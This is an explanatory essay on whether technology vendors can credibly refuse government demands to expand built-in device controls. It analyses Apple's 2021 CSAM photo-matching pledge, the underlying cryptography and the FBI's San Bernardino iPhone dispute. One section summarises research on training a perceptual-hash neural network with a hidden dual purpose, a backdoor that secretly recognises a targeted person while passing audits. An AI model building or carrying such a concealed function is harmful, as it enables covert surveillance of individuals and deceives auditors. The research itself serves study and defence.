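# Can technology vendors be trusted to refuse government demands to expand controls built into devices?

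## What makes a promise to refuse a government believable

Makers of phones, computers and chips sometimes build in a function that checks on the user or limits what the machine will do. Few people may object to the original purpose, but once the function exists, a government may want it to do more. Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021) described software, planned at first only for the United States, that would detect child sexual abuse material (CSAM) by comparing customers' photographs in the iCloud storage service with a hash list, a set of short digital fingerprints of known CSAM images. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that even a "narrowly scoped backdoor is still a backdoor", as quoted in Silicon Republic's *Apple defends tech for detecting child abuse images amid privacy concerns*. On whether a government could force it to add other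 images to the list, Apple replied in a Q&A reprinted by 9to5Mac (2021) that "we will not accede to any government's request to expand it".

Customers had to decide whether to believe that sentence. Buyers of AI chips have faced a similar decision since 2025, when the chip designer Nvidia gave its own public assurance.

A *device-level control*, such as Apple's photo matching, is a function in a device or its firmware (the low-level software that runs the hardware) that observes, reports or restricts what the device does. A *governance feature* is a device-level control on an AI chip that serves a public rule such as an export restriction. One example is *location verification*, which checks that a chip is in the country or site where the rules allow it to be. *Expansion* means using a control for more content, people, places or actions than the vendor introduced it for. A *pledge* is a vendor's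 public statement that it will refuse a government's demand for expansion. *Leverage* is what the government can take from a vendor that refuses: sales, licences, factories and the safety of its staff.

### What a government can ask for, and how

The four kinds of expansion look different on a phone and on a chip. The examples below are hypothetical.

| Expansion of | Photo matching on a phone | Location check on an AI chip |
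|---|---|---|
| Content | The list gains political leaflets | The chip reports what it is computing as well as where it is |
| People | The check spreads from users of one storage service to every phone owner | A check for export customers spreads to domestic buyers |
| Places | A function launched in one country starts up in another | A second country demands the same reports for chips on its soil |
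| Actions | A match locks the phone | A chip outside its permitted area shuts down by remote command, without its owner's consent (a *kill switch*) |

A vendor can keep its promise not to extend a control to new content, yet give in to demands to apply it in new places. The work required also varies, since adding entries to a list may need only a new file, while adding a shutdown command may need new firmware and months of testing.

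Governments can demand expanded controls through legal orders or informal pressure. A legal order rests on a statute or a court's authority and carries a penalty for disobedience. The vendor can contest it, though perhaps not in public. Britain's technical capability notices, for example, which require a company to maintain the ability to give the authorities access to data, are usually secret. Informal pressure needs no statute. An official might let a company know that its export licence or factory permit will go more smoothly if it cooperates. The company then has no order to appeal against, and if it gives in, it can present the change as its own idea. A pledge to refuse means something different in each case. Refusing a valid legal order means overturning it in court, breaking the law or leaving the country, and a vendor that only promises to refuse hasn't said which it would do.

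### Why the words alone are weak evidence

Customers can't tell from a pledge alone whether a vendor would refuse a government demand. Suppose two vendors sell similar phones. One vendor's managers would give up a large market rather than expand a control, while the other's would yield to the first serious threat. Both vendors win customers by seeming firm, so both publish the same pledge.

Economists call a statement cheap talk when making it has no direct effect on the speaker's payoff. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) explains when such statements are informative, using the example of a firm that must give a new worker, Sally, either a demanding job or an easy one without knowing her ability. In the first version, an able Sally gets a payoff of 2 from the demanding job and 0 from the easy one, while a less able Sally gets 0 and 1. Sally gains nothing by lying, so the firm can believe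 her. In the second version, a less able Sally also gets 2 from the demanding job, perhaps because it pays better. She will now claim high ability whether or not she has it, so the firm learns nothing from her claim. A vendor selling trust is in a similar position, because it benefits from promising to refuse government demands whether or not it would refuse them.

Farrell and Rabin argue that talk conveys some information when speaker and listener want partly the same thing, and they remark that people seem to lie less than game theory predicts. Apple's managers may well have meant what they wrote, but an outsider can't tell from the wording.

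Unlike Sally's claim, a public pledge can hurt the vendor if it is broken. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguishes two ways a state's leaders can make their intentions believable. They can tie their hands, by ensuring they will face a penalty if they don't follow through, or they can sink costs, by spending money in advance, as when they mobilise troops. A vendor ties its hands when it makes a pledge to millions of customers, and sinks costs when it removes a capability from a product at its own expense. Quek, in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, tested both methods and two variants in experiments and found that each can improve credibility when the costs are high. So the more a vendor would lose by breaking a pledge, the more belief the pledge deserves.

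### Binding oneself

Customers want to know whether a vendor will keep its pledge, and officials want to know whether pressing the vendor is worth the trouble. Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) is mostly about the opponent in a negotiation, here the government. His central claim is that the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself. Suppose a buyer values a house at $20,000 and wants it for $16,000. If he merely insists on the lower price, the seller can wait him out. But if he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000, any higher price would cost him more in total than the house is worth to him. A seller who knows of the bet can accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

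Schelling's everyday examples come closer to device-level controls. Some trucks carry signs that read "Alarm and lock system not subject to the driver's control." A robber gains nothing by threatening a driver who cannot open the lock. Likewise, a government gains nothing by pressuring a vendor that has removed its own ability to expand a control. If the vendor can still expand the control and only promises not to, pressure could work.

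A vendor that keeps the key can stake only its reputation, and Schelling attaches conditions to this bargaining device. The public must be able to see both the promise and the outcome; if either is secret, "the device is unavailable". He adds that an opponent without a public of its own may try to shut out the other side's public, as a secret order shuts out a vendor's customers. A promise is also less believable if officials can see a way for the vendor to reinterpret it and save face, because they will expect the vendor to do so. A threat of one large retaliation can also be evaded in small steps, none dramatic enough to trigger it. A government can ask for one more category of image or one more class of customer, each too minor to justify pulling out of a market.

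Handing the decision to a third party may help less than it seems to. In the house example, the seller can find that person and pay him a modest sum to cancel the bet. Similarly, a vendor gains little by giving its signing keys to a partner firm if the same government can take its demand to that firm instead.

### Reputation as a bond

How large must the loss of trust be before it keeps a company honest? Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, worked this out for a firm that promises high quality in a market where no court enforces the promise. The firm can cheat once, pocket the saving and lose all its future customers for that product, or it can stay honest and go on earning its margin. Write G for the one-time gain from cheating, H for the profit that honest dealing brings in each period, and r for the interest rate per period. The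 firm keeps its word if

G / H < (1 + r) / r.

At an interest rate of 5 per cent the right-hand side is 21, so cheating pays only if it brings in more than 21 periods' honest profit. That honest profit, H, counts only what the firm earns above the costs it could recover by closing down. If the price just covers those costs, H is zero and the firm always cheats. Customers who want honesty therefore have to pay a premium, which Klein and Leffler liken to protection money. Competing firms sink that premium into logos, signs and advertising that are worthless to anyone else, and the resulting brand serves as collateral that the firm forfeits if it cheats.

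By this logic, a company with high margins and a brand built on privacy has a lot to lose by breaking a promise, while a supplier of interchangeable parts has almost nothing to lose. But Klein and Leffler's model overstates the power of reputation, because it assumes that every customer learns of the cheating and is free to buy elsewhere. A buyer of AI chips who has no adequate second supplier can't punish the first one much. The temptation to cheat can also be stronger than in the model, where the firm cheats to save on materials. A vendor under pressure from a state may be trying to avoid losing its largest factory.

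### Precedent and constraint

Rulers have had the same difficulty making believable promises to the people they govern. In *Constitutions and Commitment*, North and Weingast (1989) studied how the English Crown became a credible borrower. They argue that a ruler can build a record of responsible behaviour or submit to rules that permit nothing else, and they have very seldom seen a record suffice on its own. Reputation restrains a king who expects to need another loan, but one who may lose a war and his throne cares much less about the terms of future loans. In 1617 James I borrowed about £100,000 in London for one year at 10 per cent. When the loan came due, he paid the interest but kept the principal and demanded a renewal. The lenders were not repaid until 1628.

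After the Glorious Revolution of 1688, the Crown needed Parliament's assent to change the terms of its loans and could no longer dismiss judges who displeased it. Government debt rose from about £1 million to nearly £17 million in nine years. Interest on long-term loans fell from 14 per cent in the early 1690s to 3 per cent in the 1730s. These figures cover only one country, and North and Weingast call them indications of a trend and grant that economic conditions played a part. Still, lenders advanced far more money at a much lower rate, presumably because they saw less risk.

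The lesson applies to vendors too, since a company that has behaved well in quiet years has not yet shown how it behaves when its survival is at stake. In the same article, North and Weingast also explain why Parliament, once supreme, did not start seizing property as the kings had done, and this bears more directly on device-level controls. Part of their explanation is that the central administration that enforced the royal exactions had ceased to exist in 1641. Many interests could be relied on to oppose a new one, because even a quite limited apparatus would allow later expansion. The Electronic Frontier Foundation makes the same argument against narrowly scoped backdoors.

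### When a vendor refuses

One inequality holds most of this together. A vendor that looks only at its own losses refuses a demand for expansion if

R < d × T + B.

R is the vendor's loss from refusing, counting only the leverage the government would actually use. T is the loss of trust if the vendor complies and people find out, and d is the probability that they find out. B is the cost of building what the government demands. The left-hand side is the loss from refusing, and the right-hand side is the expected loss from complying.

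Suppose, using hypothetical numbers in arbitrary units, that refusing costs a vendor 10 (R) and that it would lose 30 if the public learned it had complied (T). If the vendor would have to build the capability (B = 5) and the public has an even chance of finding out (d = 0.5), complying costs 0.5 × 30 + 5 = 20, so the vendor refuses. If the capability already exists (B = 0) and the order is secret (d = 0.2), complying costs only 0.2 × 30 = 6, so the vendor complies, even though its managers' character and the government's threat are the same.

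| Expected cost of complying, against R = 10 | Capability still to build (B = 5) | Capability exists (B = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Even chance of discovery (d = 0.5) | 20: refuses | 15: refuses |
| Secret order (d = 0.2) | 11: refuses, barely | 6: complies |

With these numbers, it takes both secrecy and an existing capability to break the pledge. A vendor that already has the capability complies once d falls below one third, while a vendor that still has to build it refuses until d falls below one sixth. If R exceeds 30, a vendor with the capability complies even when everyone can see it.

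A *credible commitment* is a promise that others can expect a vendor to keep because breaking it would be impossible, visible or costly. These three conditions correspond to the terms on the right-hand side. Breaking the promise is impossible when no budget can meet B, visible when d is close to 1, and costly when T is large. The pledge works through T, since customers punish a broken promise harder than a quiet change of policy. Because d multiplies T, the pledge deters least when the order is secret and d is low. If the pledge accounts for half of the T of 30, it adds 7.5 to the cost of complying when d is 0.5 but only 3 when d is 0.2.

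The inequality omits executives' convictions, which would lead some to refuse at a loss. Klein and Leffler likewise assume that managers place no value on honesty for its own sake. The inequality also omits criminal penalties on staff, which favor compliance because a local manager facing prison may not weigh the parent company's brand at all. Giving in to one government may also bring demands from others, a cost that belongs on the right-hand side and is hard to estimate. Finally, the inequality treats the dispute as a single decision, though it often lasts a long time. Dutta (2024) built a bargaining model on Schelling's theory in which commitment comes from the cost of conceding. In one of its outcomes, deadlock is followed by a costly concession, so a vendor could refuse in the first year and give in during the third.

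### Questions for judging a pledge

Someone who has to decide how far to rely on a pledge can take the following questions in order.

1. **What exactly did the vendor promise?** The wording may cover new content and omit new places or actions, or cover requests and omit binding orders.
2. **How has the vendor acted under pressure?** Refusals and concessions both count, along with what each would have cost.
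3. **What does that record predict?** Past refusals are informative only as far as R, d, T and B were similar then to what they are now.
4. **Who has leverage over the vendor?** The answer may include governments other than the one that asked for the control in the first place.
5. **What stops an expansion if the vendor's will fails?** Candidates are a design that makes the expansion impossible or expensive, a way for outsiders to see it, and a law or contract that penalises it.

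## What Apple promised in 2021 and what stood behind it

Apple announced its photo-matching plan in the first week of August 2021 and spent much of the month defending it. It published a FAQ containing the pledge on 9 August, then revised the FAQ and added a longer document on how someone might abuse the system. Apple therefore gave customers both a promise and a fairly detailed description of the mechanisms meant to keep the search narrow.

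### How the matching would have worked

The search starts from a list of known images. In the United States, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) is the only non-governmental organisation that may legally possess CSAM, so Apple can't compile the list itself. NCMEC and other child-safety organisations hash the images they hold and send Apple the hashes.

Apple's NeuralHash is a *perceptual* hash. A neural network turns a picture into a 96-bit number that should stay the same when someone crops the picture slightly, resizes it or converts it to black and white. An ordinary cryptographic hash changes completely if a single pixel changes, so evading detection would be trivial with one.

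Apple then scrambles ("blinds") the listed hashes and builds the resulting table into the operating system. Eric Rescorla, who analysed the design on his blog Educated Guesswork, explained that only Apple knows the key used for the blinding. Someone who extracts the table from a phone therefore can't read the list.

The phone must compare a photo with a list it can't read, and Apple must learn only about matches. The technique for this is private set intersection, which lets two parties find the items their sets share while hiding the rest. *The Apple PSI System* (Bhowmick, Boneh and colleagues, 2021) sets out the mathematics. A slightly simplified version follows.

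Apple chooses a secret number a. It works with points on an elliptic curve, which a computer can easily add together or multiply by a whole number, while recovering that number from the result is infeasible. Apple publishes L = aG, where G is a fixed public point. For each listed hash x it stores P = aH(x), where H turns a hash into a point on the curve. When the phone is about to upload a photo with hash y, it looks up the table cell where y would sit if it were listed, and reads the P stored there. It picks two random numbers, b and c, and computes

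Q = bH(y) + cG and S = bP + cL.

The phone encrypts its information about the photo with a key derived from S and sends Apple the result together with Q. Apple multiplies Q by its secret number, a. If y is on the list, then P = aH(y), so S = abH(y) + acG = aQ, and Apple can derive the key. If y is not on the list, S is a random point and Apple can't decrypt the information. The phone doesn't have a, so it can't determine whether y is on the list.

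Even a match opens only the outer layer of the phone's package, which Apple called a safety voucher. A second layer of encryption protects the photo's hash and a low-resolution copy, and each matching voucher gives Apple one share of the key to that layer. Apple's technology summary used the example of a secret split into a thousand shares with a threshold of ten. Any ten shares reveal the secret, but nine reveal nothing. This works because two points determine a straight line, while one point leaves every slope possible, and curves of higher degree need more points. The phone also sends some fake vouchers that look like matches, so that Apple can't count the real ones in an account below the threshold.

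Once an account passes the threshold, Apple's servers open the matching vouchers and check the low-resolution copies against the list with a second, independent hash. Apple employees then look at the copies and, if they confirm that the images are CSAM, disable the account and report it to NCMEC, which works with law enforcement. The user can appeal to get the account back.

### Thirty matches and one in a trillion

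Parsons noted in *The Problems and Complications of Apple Monitoring for Child Sexual Abuse Material* that Apple at first kept the threshold secret so that people couldn't game it. After a week of criticism, Apple (2021) said in its *Security Threat Model Review* that it expected to start with a threshold of 30 images, and claimed that the chance of wrongly flagging any given account would be below one in a trillion.

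Apple based the claim on a test in which it compared 100 million photographs that were not CSAM against NCMEC's hashes and got three false matches. It also tested about 500,000 images of adult pornography and got none. To be safe, it assumed a rate of one false match per million photos, which it described as two orders of magnitude worse than the measured rate (the ratio is about 33). At that rate, a library of a million photos would contain one false match on average. If false matches were independent, the chance of 30 would be roughly 1 in 10³³, which leaves a wide margin for the claim.

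The weak point in Apple's figure for whole accounts is the assumption that false matches are independent. For *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, a 2026 security conference paper, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel extracted NeuralHash from an iPhone and looked for unaltered pictures that happen to share a hash. With an ideal 96-bit hash, they would have expected to need about 2⁴⁸ (280 trillion) pictures to find a pair, but they found several pairs among 2¹⁶ (65,536) photographs of faces. Those photographs form about 2.1 billion pairs, so any two given photographs are still unlikely to match. But a phone compares each photo with a whole list, and a family's library shows the same few faces thousands of times, so false matches could cluster. Apple told the researchers that it had reproduced all their results. The researchers used celebrity portraits and had no access to the real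 list, so they haven't shown that Apple's figure is wrong, but it looks much less reliable than it did in 2021.

The error rate measures only accidents, so it would not change if a government got its own images onto the list and they matched as designed. The threshold does more to restrain expansion, because an account with a single banned leaflet would remain unreadable. A government would have to list enough material for its targets to hold 30 items each, or get the threshold lowered.

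### What Apple promised, and what it left out

The pledge exists in two versions. In the FAQ of 9 August, which John Gruber quoted in Daring Fireball's *Apple Publishes FAQ for Their New Child Safety Features (PDF)* (2021), Apple's answer to whether governments could force it to add other images to the list begins "Apple will refuse any such demands." In the revised version, Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children Frequently Asked Questions* (2021), the answer begins "No" and continues "Apple would refuse such demands", and Apple then adds that the design itself prevents such additions. Both versions contain the sentence that Apple will not accede to any government's request to expand the technology.

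The pledge is very firm on content. Apple committed to detecting only CSAM, and in the threat review it added that it would refuse to have its reviewers report anything else.

Apple was much less firm about where the system would be used. Three days before the FAQ came out, it said it would consider introducing the system elsewhere country by country, according to MacRumors' *Apple Addresses CSAM Detection Concerns, Will Consider Expanding System on Per-Country Basis* (2021). A second government asking for the same search in its own country would therefore have been asking for something Apple was already prepared to consider. Apple also remained free to widen the programme on its own initiative, because the pledge covers only requests from governments. It wrote in its technology summary, "Our efforts will evolve and expand over time."

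The pledge also covers only one system. "This technology" means the matching of photos in iCloud, so Apple could have added a new scanner for messages, or for files that never leave the phone, without strictly breaking the pledge. The Messages feature that Apple announced at the same time, which warns children about sexually explicit pictures, used different software, so the pledge did not cover it.

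Apple wrote that it would continue to refuse government demands "in the future" and gave no end date, but it made no commitment about what would happen if it redesigned or replaced the system.

The largest omission was what Apple would do about a binding order. Steven Murdoch, a security researcher, pointed out on the blog Bentham's Gaze in August 2021 that Apple hadn't said whether it would comply with such an order or leave the market. 9to5Mac made a related objection, that the promise assumes Apple would be legally free to refuse, and cited Apple's concessions in China. A promise to switch the feature off in any country that ordered an expansion would have answered both objections, since customers could have checked whether Apple kept it. The FAQ contains no such promise. It also offers no commitment to tell users about a demand, no compensation and no outside body to which they could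 complain.

Apple offered its record instead of a remedy, writing that it had "steadfastly refused" earlier government demands to weaken users' privacy. The best known of those demands led to its 2016 dispute with the FBI over a locked iPhone.

### What the mathematics enforced and what Apple enforced

Apple wrote in the threat review that a user "need not trust Apple" to be confident that the system works as advertised. Some of the limits on the search came close to that standard, but others held only if Apple followed its own procedures.

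| Limit on the search | What held it in place | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Apple can't open vouchers for photos that aren't on the list | Cryptography | A longer list, or new software |
| Apple can't open matching vouchers below the threshold | Cryptography, with the number set in Apple's software | An update with a lower number |
| The phone checks only photos bound for iCloud | Apple's software | An update |
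| The list contains only CSAM | The organisations' honesty and Apple's way of combining their lists | Bad entries from two jurisdictions, or a change in Apple's procedure |
| Everyone gets the same list | Apple's practice of shipping one operating system worldwide | A change of practice, which researchers might notice |
| Reviewers report only CSAM | Apple's instructions to its staff | New instructions |

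The cryptography protects photos that are not on the list, whatever the list contains. Bhowmick and colleagues define the user's privacy to mean that Apple's server learns nothing beyond the result of comparing the user's photos with the set of hashes Apple supplied. The equations above do not depend on x being the hash of an abuse image. If x were the hash of a political leaflet, the same steps would open the vouchers of people who own the leaflet.

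In *Technical Assessment of CSAM Detection*, which Apple published, the cryptographer Pinkas wrote that the underlying techniques are well established and well tested, and that the system can reveal no information about non-CSAM content. The mathematics supports only a narrower claim, that the system reveals nothing about content that isn't on the list. The two claims are equivalent only if every entry on the list is CSAM, which the protocol can't check.

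### Two jurisdictions

To address the problem of the list, Apple said it would put a hash on phones only if at least two child-safety organisations in separate sovereign jurisdictions had each submitted it. Apple added this rule after the first announcement. Its technology summary and the answers that Gruber quoted on 9 August mentioned child-safety organisations besides NCMEC, but neither required two organisations to submit the same hash. ITPro's *Apple shifts stance on CSAM scanning following widespread criticism* reported the rule as a change of stance.

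A government that wants to find people who keep photographs of a banned protest might order its country's child-safety organisation to slip hashes of those photographs into its list. The rule works well in this case. No organisation abroad has submitted the same hashes, so Apple rejects them without having to defy anyone or know what the photographs show.

If two governments want the same entries added, each can press its own organisation to include them, and the entries will pass. Apple acknowledged this in the review and relied on human review as the remaining protection. The likelihood depends on the content, since governments that disagree about protest may well agree about terrorism. Several were already acting together on encryption. The Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) were jointly pressing for searches of this kind, and the European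 Union wanted such searches to cover terrorism and organised crime as well. The rule's strength also depends on which organisations Apple accepts. The FAQ and the review name only NCMEC, so outsiders couldn't judge how independent the second organisation would be.

The two-jurisdiction rule protects users from a corrupted organisation and protects Apple from being deceived by one, but it doesn't stop Apple from changing the rule. Apple itself receives the lists, compares them and builds the table, so a government with power over Apple could order it to accept one agency's list without a second. That government wouldn't need to involve the organisations abroad.

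### One list for the world, and an audit

Apple planned to ship the same table to every iPhone and iPad as part of the signed operating system, with no separate download. Apple argued that this made it impossible to give a particular person a different table. It also makes expansion riskier for Apple, because an entry added for one country would be on phones everywhere, and Apple would have to answer for it to all its customers.

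But the single list doesn't determine where the search runs. Apple planned to ship the same software worldwide and start matching only in the United States, so some setting had to control which users the matching applied to. A government wouldn't need its own version of the operating system to have the search turned on for its citizens.

To let outsiders check the list, Apple promised to publish a root hash, a single fingerprint of the whole encrypted table, for every version of the operating system. Users could compare this hash with the value shown on their own phone. For an audit, each organisation would attest to the list it had sent, and Apple would then prove to the auditor, in a secure room on its own campus, that the table contained exactly the overlap of those lists.

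These checks offer some protection against an order to Apple. Apple would fail an honest audit if it had secretly added the protest photographs, and a table built for one country would have a root hash that didn't match the published one. In the previous section's inequality, the audit raises d, the chance that people find out. But Apple invites the auditor, and a government that can order Apple to add the photographs may also be able to order it to postpone the audit.

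The audit doesn't protect against corrupted organisations, because the auditor only confirms that the table matches the submitted lists and never sees the pictures, which few people could lawfully view anyway. The root hash would also change with each legitimate update, so an outsider could see that the list had changed but not why. Cryptographic proofs of who approved a list can partly address this problem, but they can't show the public what the images are.

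The remaining safeguard was human review. If the protest photographs got onto the list and an account held 30 of them, an Apple employee would open the low-resolution copies, see a crowd in a square and file no report. Apple was right that a secret change to the list would not be enough to get anyone reported. Gruber called this step the key to the system's trustworthiness, but he also wondered how it would cope with volume. Facebook had reported 20 million instances of CSAM to NCMEC the year before, and a reviewer working through many genuine cases might miss an innocent one. More important for the pledge, the reviewers work for Apple. Any expansion has to get past them, so Apple would know about it, and the pledge depends on what Apple does when the government orders it to expand the system.

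### The critics' case

*Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) makes the fullest argument against the plan. Fourteen computer scientists and cryptographers wrote it, including Whitfield Diffie and Ronald Rivest, two of the founders of public-key cryptography. The paper examines client-side scanning, their term for software that searches material on the user's own device before encryption or after decryption. They wrote that "only policy decisions" prevent a search for abuse images from becoming a search for whatever else interests a government, and that only the lack of a software update keeps it from covering text, voice and video.

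They expected the pressure to come through the law, and wrote that the European Union, Britain and Australia already had laws under which they could make companies retarget *existing* scanning techniques. A company that already has a scanner can't argue that a government is asking it to invent one. Outside the richer democracies, they expected fewer legal constraints and more targets, including LGBTQ+ content and political activists. Some expansions might begin with a good cause. They would not have been surprised by pressure to add face recognition, for example, because NCMEC's mission includes finding missing children.

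One precedent was Green Dam, a filter that China required on all new PCs from 2009. The authorities presented it as protection against pornography, but it also searched for phrases such as "Falun Gong", the name of a banned spiritual movement, and reported them. The comparison is imperfect, since the Chinese government wanted that capability from the start and didn't have to make a reluctant vendor expand an existing system. Green Dam still shows that users may have trouble telling what a scanner looks for from its stated purpose.

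Abelson and colleagues also described an attack that the two-jurisdiction rule would not catch. Someone slightly alters a real abuse image so that its perceptual hash equals that of an unrelated picture, such as a photograph of the Tiananmen protests. Organisations in two countries could then add the altered image in good faith, because it does show abuse, without knowing that the list would also match the protest photograph. Apple's second hash is a reasonable defence, because the protest photograph would probably fail that check. But as Rescorla pointed out in Educated Guesswork, the second hash has to stay secret, or an attacker can craft an image that matches both. That secrecy also prevents outsiders from inspecting the defence.

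Anunay Kulshrestha and Jonathan Mayer of Princeton University reached a similar view after building a system of this kind themselves. Their design would work with any list, and they warned that a service could swap lists without its users knowing. Kurt Opsahl of the Electronic Frontier Foundation summed up the objection in the title of an August 2021 post, *If You Build It, They Will Come*.

Apple's main reply, in its FAQ, was that other companies scan all the photos their users store in the cloud, whereas Apple would learn only about accounts with a collection of matches. That would have been true at launch, and a customer who compared the two systems as described would have had good reason to prefer Apple's. The critics were worried about later versions. A scanner on a company's servers can reach only what people upload, but Abelson and colleagues thought it would take "a minimal change"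 to point a scanner on the phone at files the owner never meant to share.

A defender of Apple could also say that the danger was not new, because Apple regularly updates its operating systems and a government could always order it to write a scanner and include it in the next update. This objection is serious, and it is correct about what Apple is able to do, but it ignores B, the cost of building what the government demands. Before the plan, a government would have had to make Apple design a hash, a matching protocol, a reporting channel and a review team. With the system in place, it would have needed only new entries in a list and new instructions for the reviewers. B would have dropped to almost nothing for new images but remained substantial for text or video.

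Abelson and colleagues praised Apple for publishing the design and for delaying the launch after researchers demonstrated attacks on NeuralHash. But they thought Apple had failed to produce a trustworthy system even with some of the best talent in the field, and they took this as evidence against the whole approach.

### A hash function with a second purpose

Most of this argument is about the list. Jain, Creţu and colleagues at Imperial College London asked in *Deep perceptual hashing algorithms with hidden dual purpose* (2023) whether someone could hide an expansion in the hash function instead. Apple had written that NeuralHash contains no extracted features such as faces and only decides whether two pictures are versions of the same image. The researchers tried to build a function that appears to do only this but also recognises one particular person.

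The team started from a model that had won a Facebook competition for detecting copied images. The model converts a picture into 256 numbers, and training makes these numbers more similar for edited copies of the same picture and less similar for different pictures. The team trained ordinary versions this way as a benchmark. They then trained dual-purpose versions the same way, except that training also made the numbers more similar for different photographs of a chosen person.

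In their scenario, the attacker supplies the hash function, perhaps under a government mandate, has some photographs of the target, and can add a few images to the list. Auditors may inspect the list, so the added images must look like illegal material. With just one such image on the list, the function identified the target 67 per cent of the time, including in photographs it had never seen, and it detected copies of illegal images just as well as before. It did not react to faces in general or match other people's faces, so ordinary testing would be unlikely to expose it.

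At that rate, and if it applied evenly across someone's photos, an account with about 45 pictures of the target would produce 30 matches. The comparison is rough because Jain and colleagues counted two hashes as a match when they were close enough, whereas Apple's protocol required them to be identical. They also assume that the attacker controls the hashing algorithm and can see the flagged images. An outsider could have done neither with Apple's system, because Apple wrote NeuralHash itself and its reviewers would have seen ordinary snapshots and reported nothing. Jain and colleagues consider access to the flagged images realistic because a law could require companies to send them straight to the authorities.

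They showed that a clean list and good results on known images can't establish what a neural hash function looks for, though they neither found nor claimed to find a hidden purpose in NeuralHash. Apple's promised audit covered the list. For the matching software, Apple relied on researchers inspecting the code, but a model's millions of parameters are far harder to read than code.

### Withdrawal

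Apple had planned to release the feature by the end of 2021 but postponed it, citing feedback from customers, advocacy groups, researchers and others. It then said nothing more about the feature for a year, and in December 2022 it dropped the plan (MacRumors, *Apple Abandons Controversial Plans to Detect Known CSAM in iCloud Photos*, 2022).

Apple gave its fullest explanation in August 2023, after the Heat Initiative, a child-safety group, demanded that it detect, report and remove CSAM from iCloud. MacRumors' *Apple Provides Further Clarity on Why It Abandoned Plan to Detect CSAM* (2023) reproduced the reply by Erik Neuenschwander, Apple's director of user privacy and child safety. He called the material abhorrent, but argued that scanning for one type of content would open the door to bulk surveillance and create a desire to search other messaging systems and types of content. The Electronic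 Frontier Foundation and *Bugs in our Pockets* had made much the same argument to Apple two years earlier.

In 2021 Apple told customers that its design and its refusal of government demands would keep the search narrow, but by 2023 it cited the pressure to widen such a search as a reason not to build one. Neuenschwander was defending a decision Apple had already made against a group campaigning to reverse it, so he had good reason to use the strongest argument available. Even so, Apple knew its own system and its dealings with governments better than any outsider did, and it no longer offered its promise to refuse as a sufficient answer.

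Apple never shipped the system, so no government could ask it to expand a working scanner, and the pledge went untested. The withdrawal shows that Apple will give up a finished design when enough customers and experts object. We still don't know whether it would have held out against a state, because yielding to public pressure in 2021 was also the easiest course for Apple.

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel report that NeuralHash, the plan's fingerprinting step, is still on all Apple devices even though the plan ended, and that Apple hasn't disclosed why. They also report that both Britain and the European Union have proposed scanning on users' devices. If either made scanning compulsory, Apple would already have the fingerprinting step installed but would still have to supply the list, the vouchers and the reviewers.

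## Where Apple refused: the FBI, Britain and India

In 2021 Apple asked customers to trust its pledge partly because it had refused governments before. It has refused governments in the United States, Britain and India, but some of their demands would have made Apple build something new, while others were for wider use of something it already had.

### The San Bernardino phone

On 2 December 2015 Syed Rizwan Farook and his wife, Tashfeen Malik, killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, before police shot them dead. Farook worked for the county, and the FBI recovered his work phone, an iPhone 5c. The FBI had a warrant and the county's consent to search it, but nobody knew the passcode.

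Apple gave the FBI Farook's iCloud backups, which it could read because it held the encryption keys. The latest backup dated from 19 October, so anything he saved in the six weeks before the attack was only on the phone.

A four-digit passcode has 10,000 possibilities, but the iPhone's software made guessing impractical. It imposed growing delays after wrong guesses and, if Farook had switched on a certain setting, would make the data permanently unreadable after ten wrong guesses. The FBI couldn't install software that lacked these limits, because an iPhone runs only operating systems that Apple has signed with its secret key.

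On 16 February 2016 Sheri Pym, a federal magistrate judge, ordered Apple to supply a special version of the operating system. It had to skip the erasure, remove the added delays and let the FBI enter guesses electronically instead of by hand. Apple had to tie the software to that one phone but could keep it on its own premises. Each guess would still take the phone about 80 milliseconds, so the FBI could have tried every four-digit code in about 13 minutes and every six-digit code in about 22 hours.

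Pym relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets federal courts issue orders "necessary or appropriate in aid of their respective jurisdictions". In 1977 the Supreme Court had used it to make a telephone company help the FBI record the numbers a suspect dialled. The justices considered how closely the company was connected to the matter, how much the order burdened it, and whether investigators could manage without its help.

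Apple refused, and its chief executive, Tim Cook, explained why in an open letter to customers. In court, Apple argued that the burden was unreasonable. Erik Neuenschwander, who defended Apple's decision on photo scanning seven years later, estimated that six to ten employees would need two to four weeks to produce the software. That is at most 40 weeks of one person's work, which is little for Apple, so its lawyers put more weight on the demands that would follow. The Manhattan district attorney alone had 175 locked iPhones waiting. Apple expected to have to repeat the work for one prosecutor after another, or keep the software and guard it against thieves.

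Apple also argued that the order violated its First Amendment right to free speech. American courts had treated computer code as a form of expression, so Apple argued that being made to write and sign code it considered dangerous would force it to say something it didn't believe. The Justice Department answered that the software would perform a function without expressing a message, and that nobody outside Apple and the FBI need ever see it.

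Prosecutors also hinted at a way around both arguments. They suggested in a footnote that if Apple preferred not to do the work, the government could ask for the company's source code and signing key. The FBI could then have written the software itself.

On 21 March, the day before the hearing, the Justice Department asked for a delay because an outside party had shown the FBI a possible way into the phone. A week later the department reported that the FBI had the data and no longer needed Apple's help, and Pym withdrew the order.

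Apple paid legal fees and lost some popularity in the dispute. Donald Trump, then a presidential candidate, called for a boycott. In a Pew Research Center poll, 51 per cent of Americans thought Apple should unlock the phone and 38 per cent thought it should not. But Apple lost no market and paid no fine. Cook had said he was prepared to go to the Supreme Court, but Apple never had to decide whether to obey a final order.

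In 2018 the Justice Department's inspector general, its internal watchdog, reported on whether the FBI had needed Apple's help to open the phone. He found that FBI officials had told Congress the truth when they testified that they couldn't open it, but that they had not looked very hard for a way to do so. The head of an FBI unit that specialises in breaking into devices learned of the problem only days before the government went to court, and he knew of a contractor that was almost 90 per cent of the way to a solution. At least some in the FBI wanted a legal precedent as well as the data. The head of another unit, which had been handling the phone, was frustrated when the contractor succeeded, because the case against Apple could no longer go ahead.

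### The New York phone

In a second case, federal agents in Brooklyn wanted data from the iPhone of a drug suspect, Jun Feng. The phone ran iOS 7, an older operating system, and Apple could already extract some data from such phones without the passcode. According to the government, Apple had done so for investigators about 70 times.

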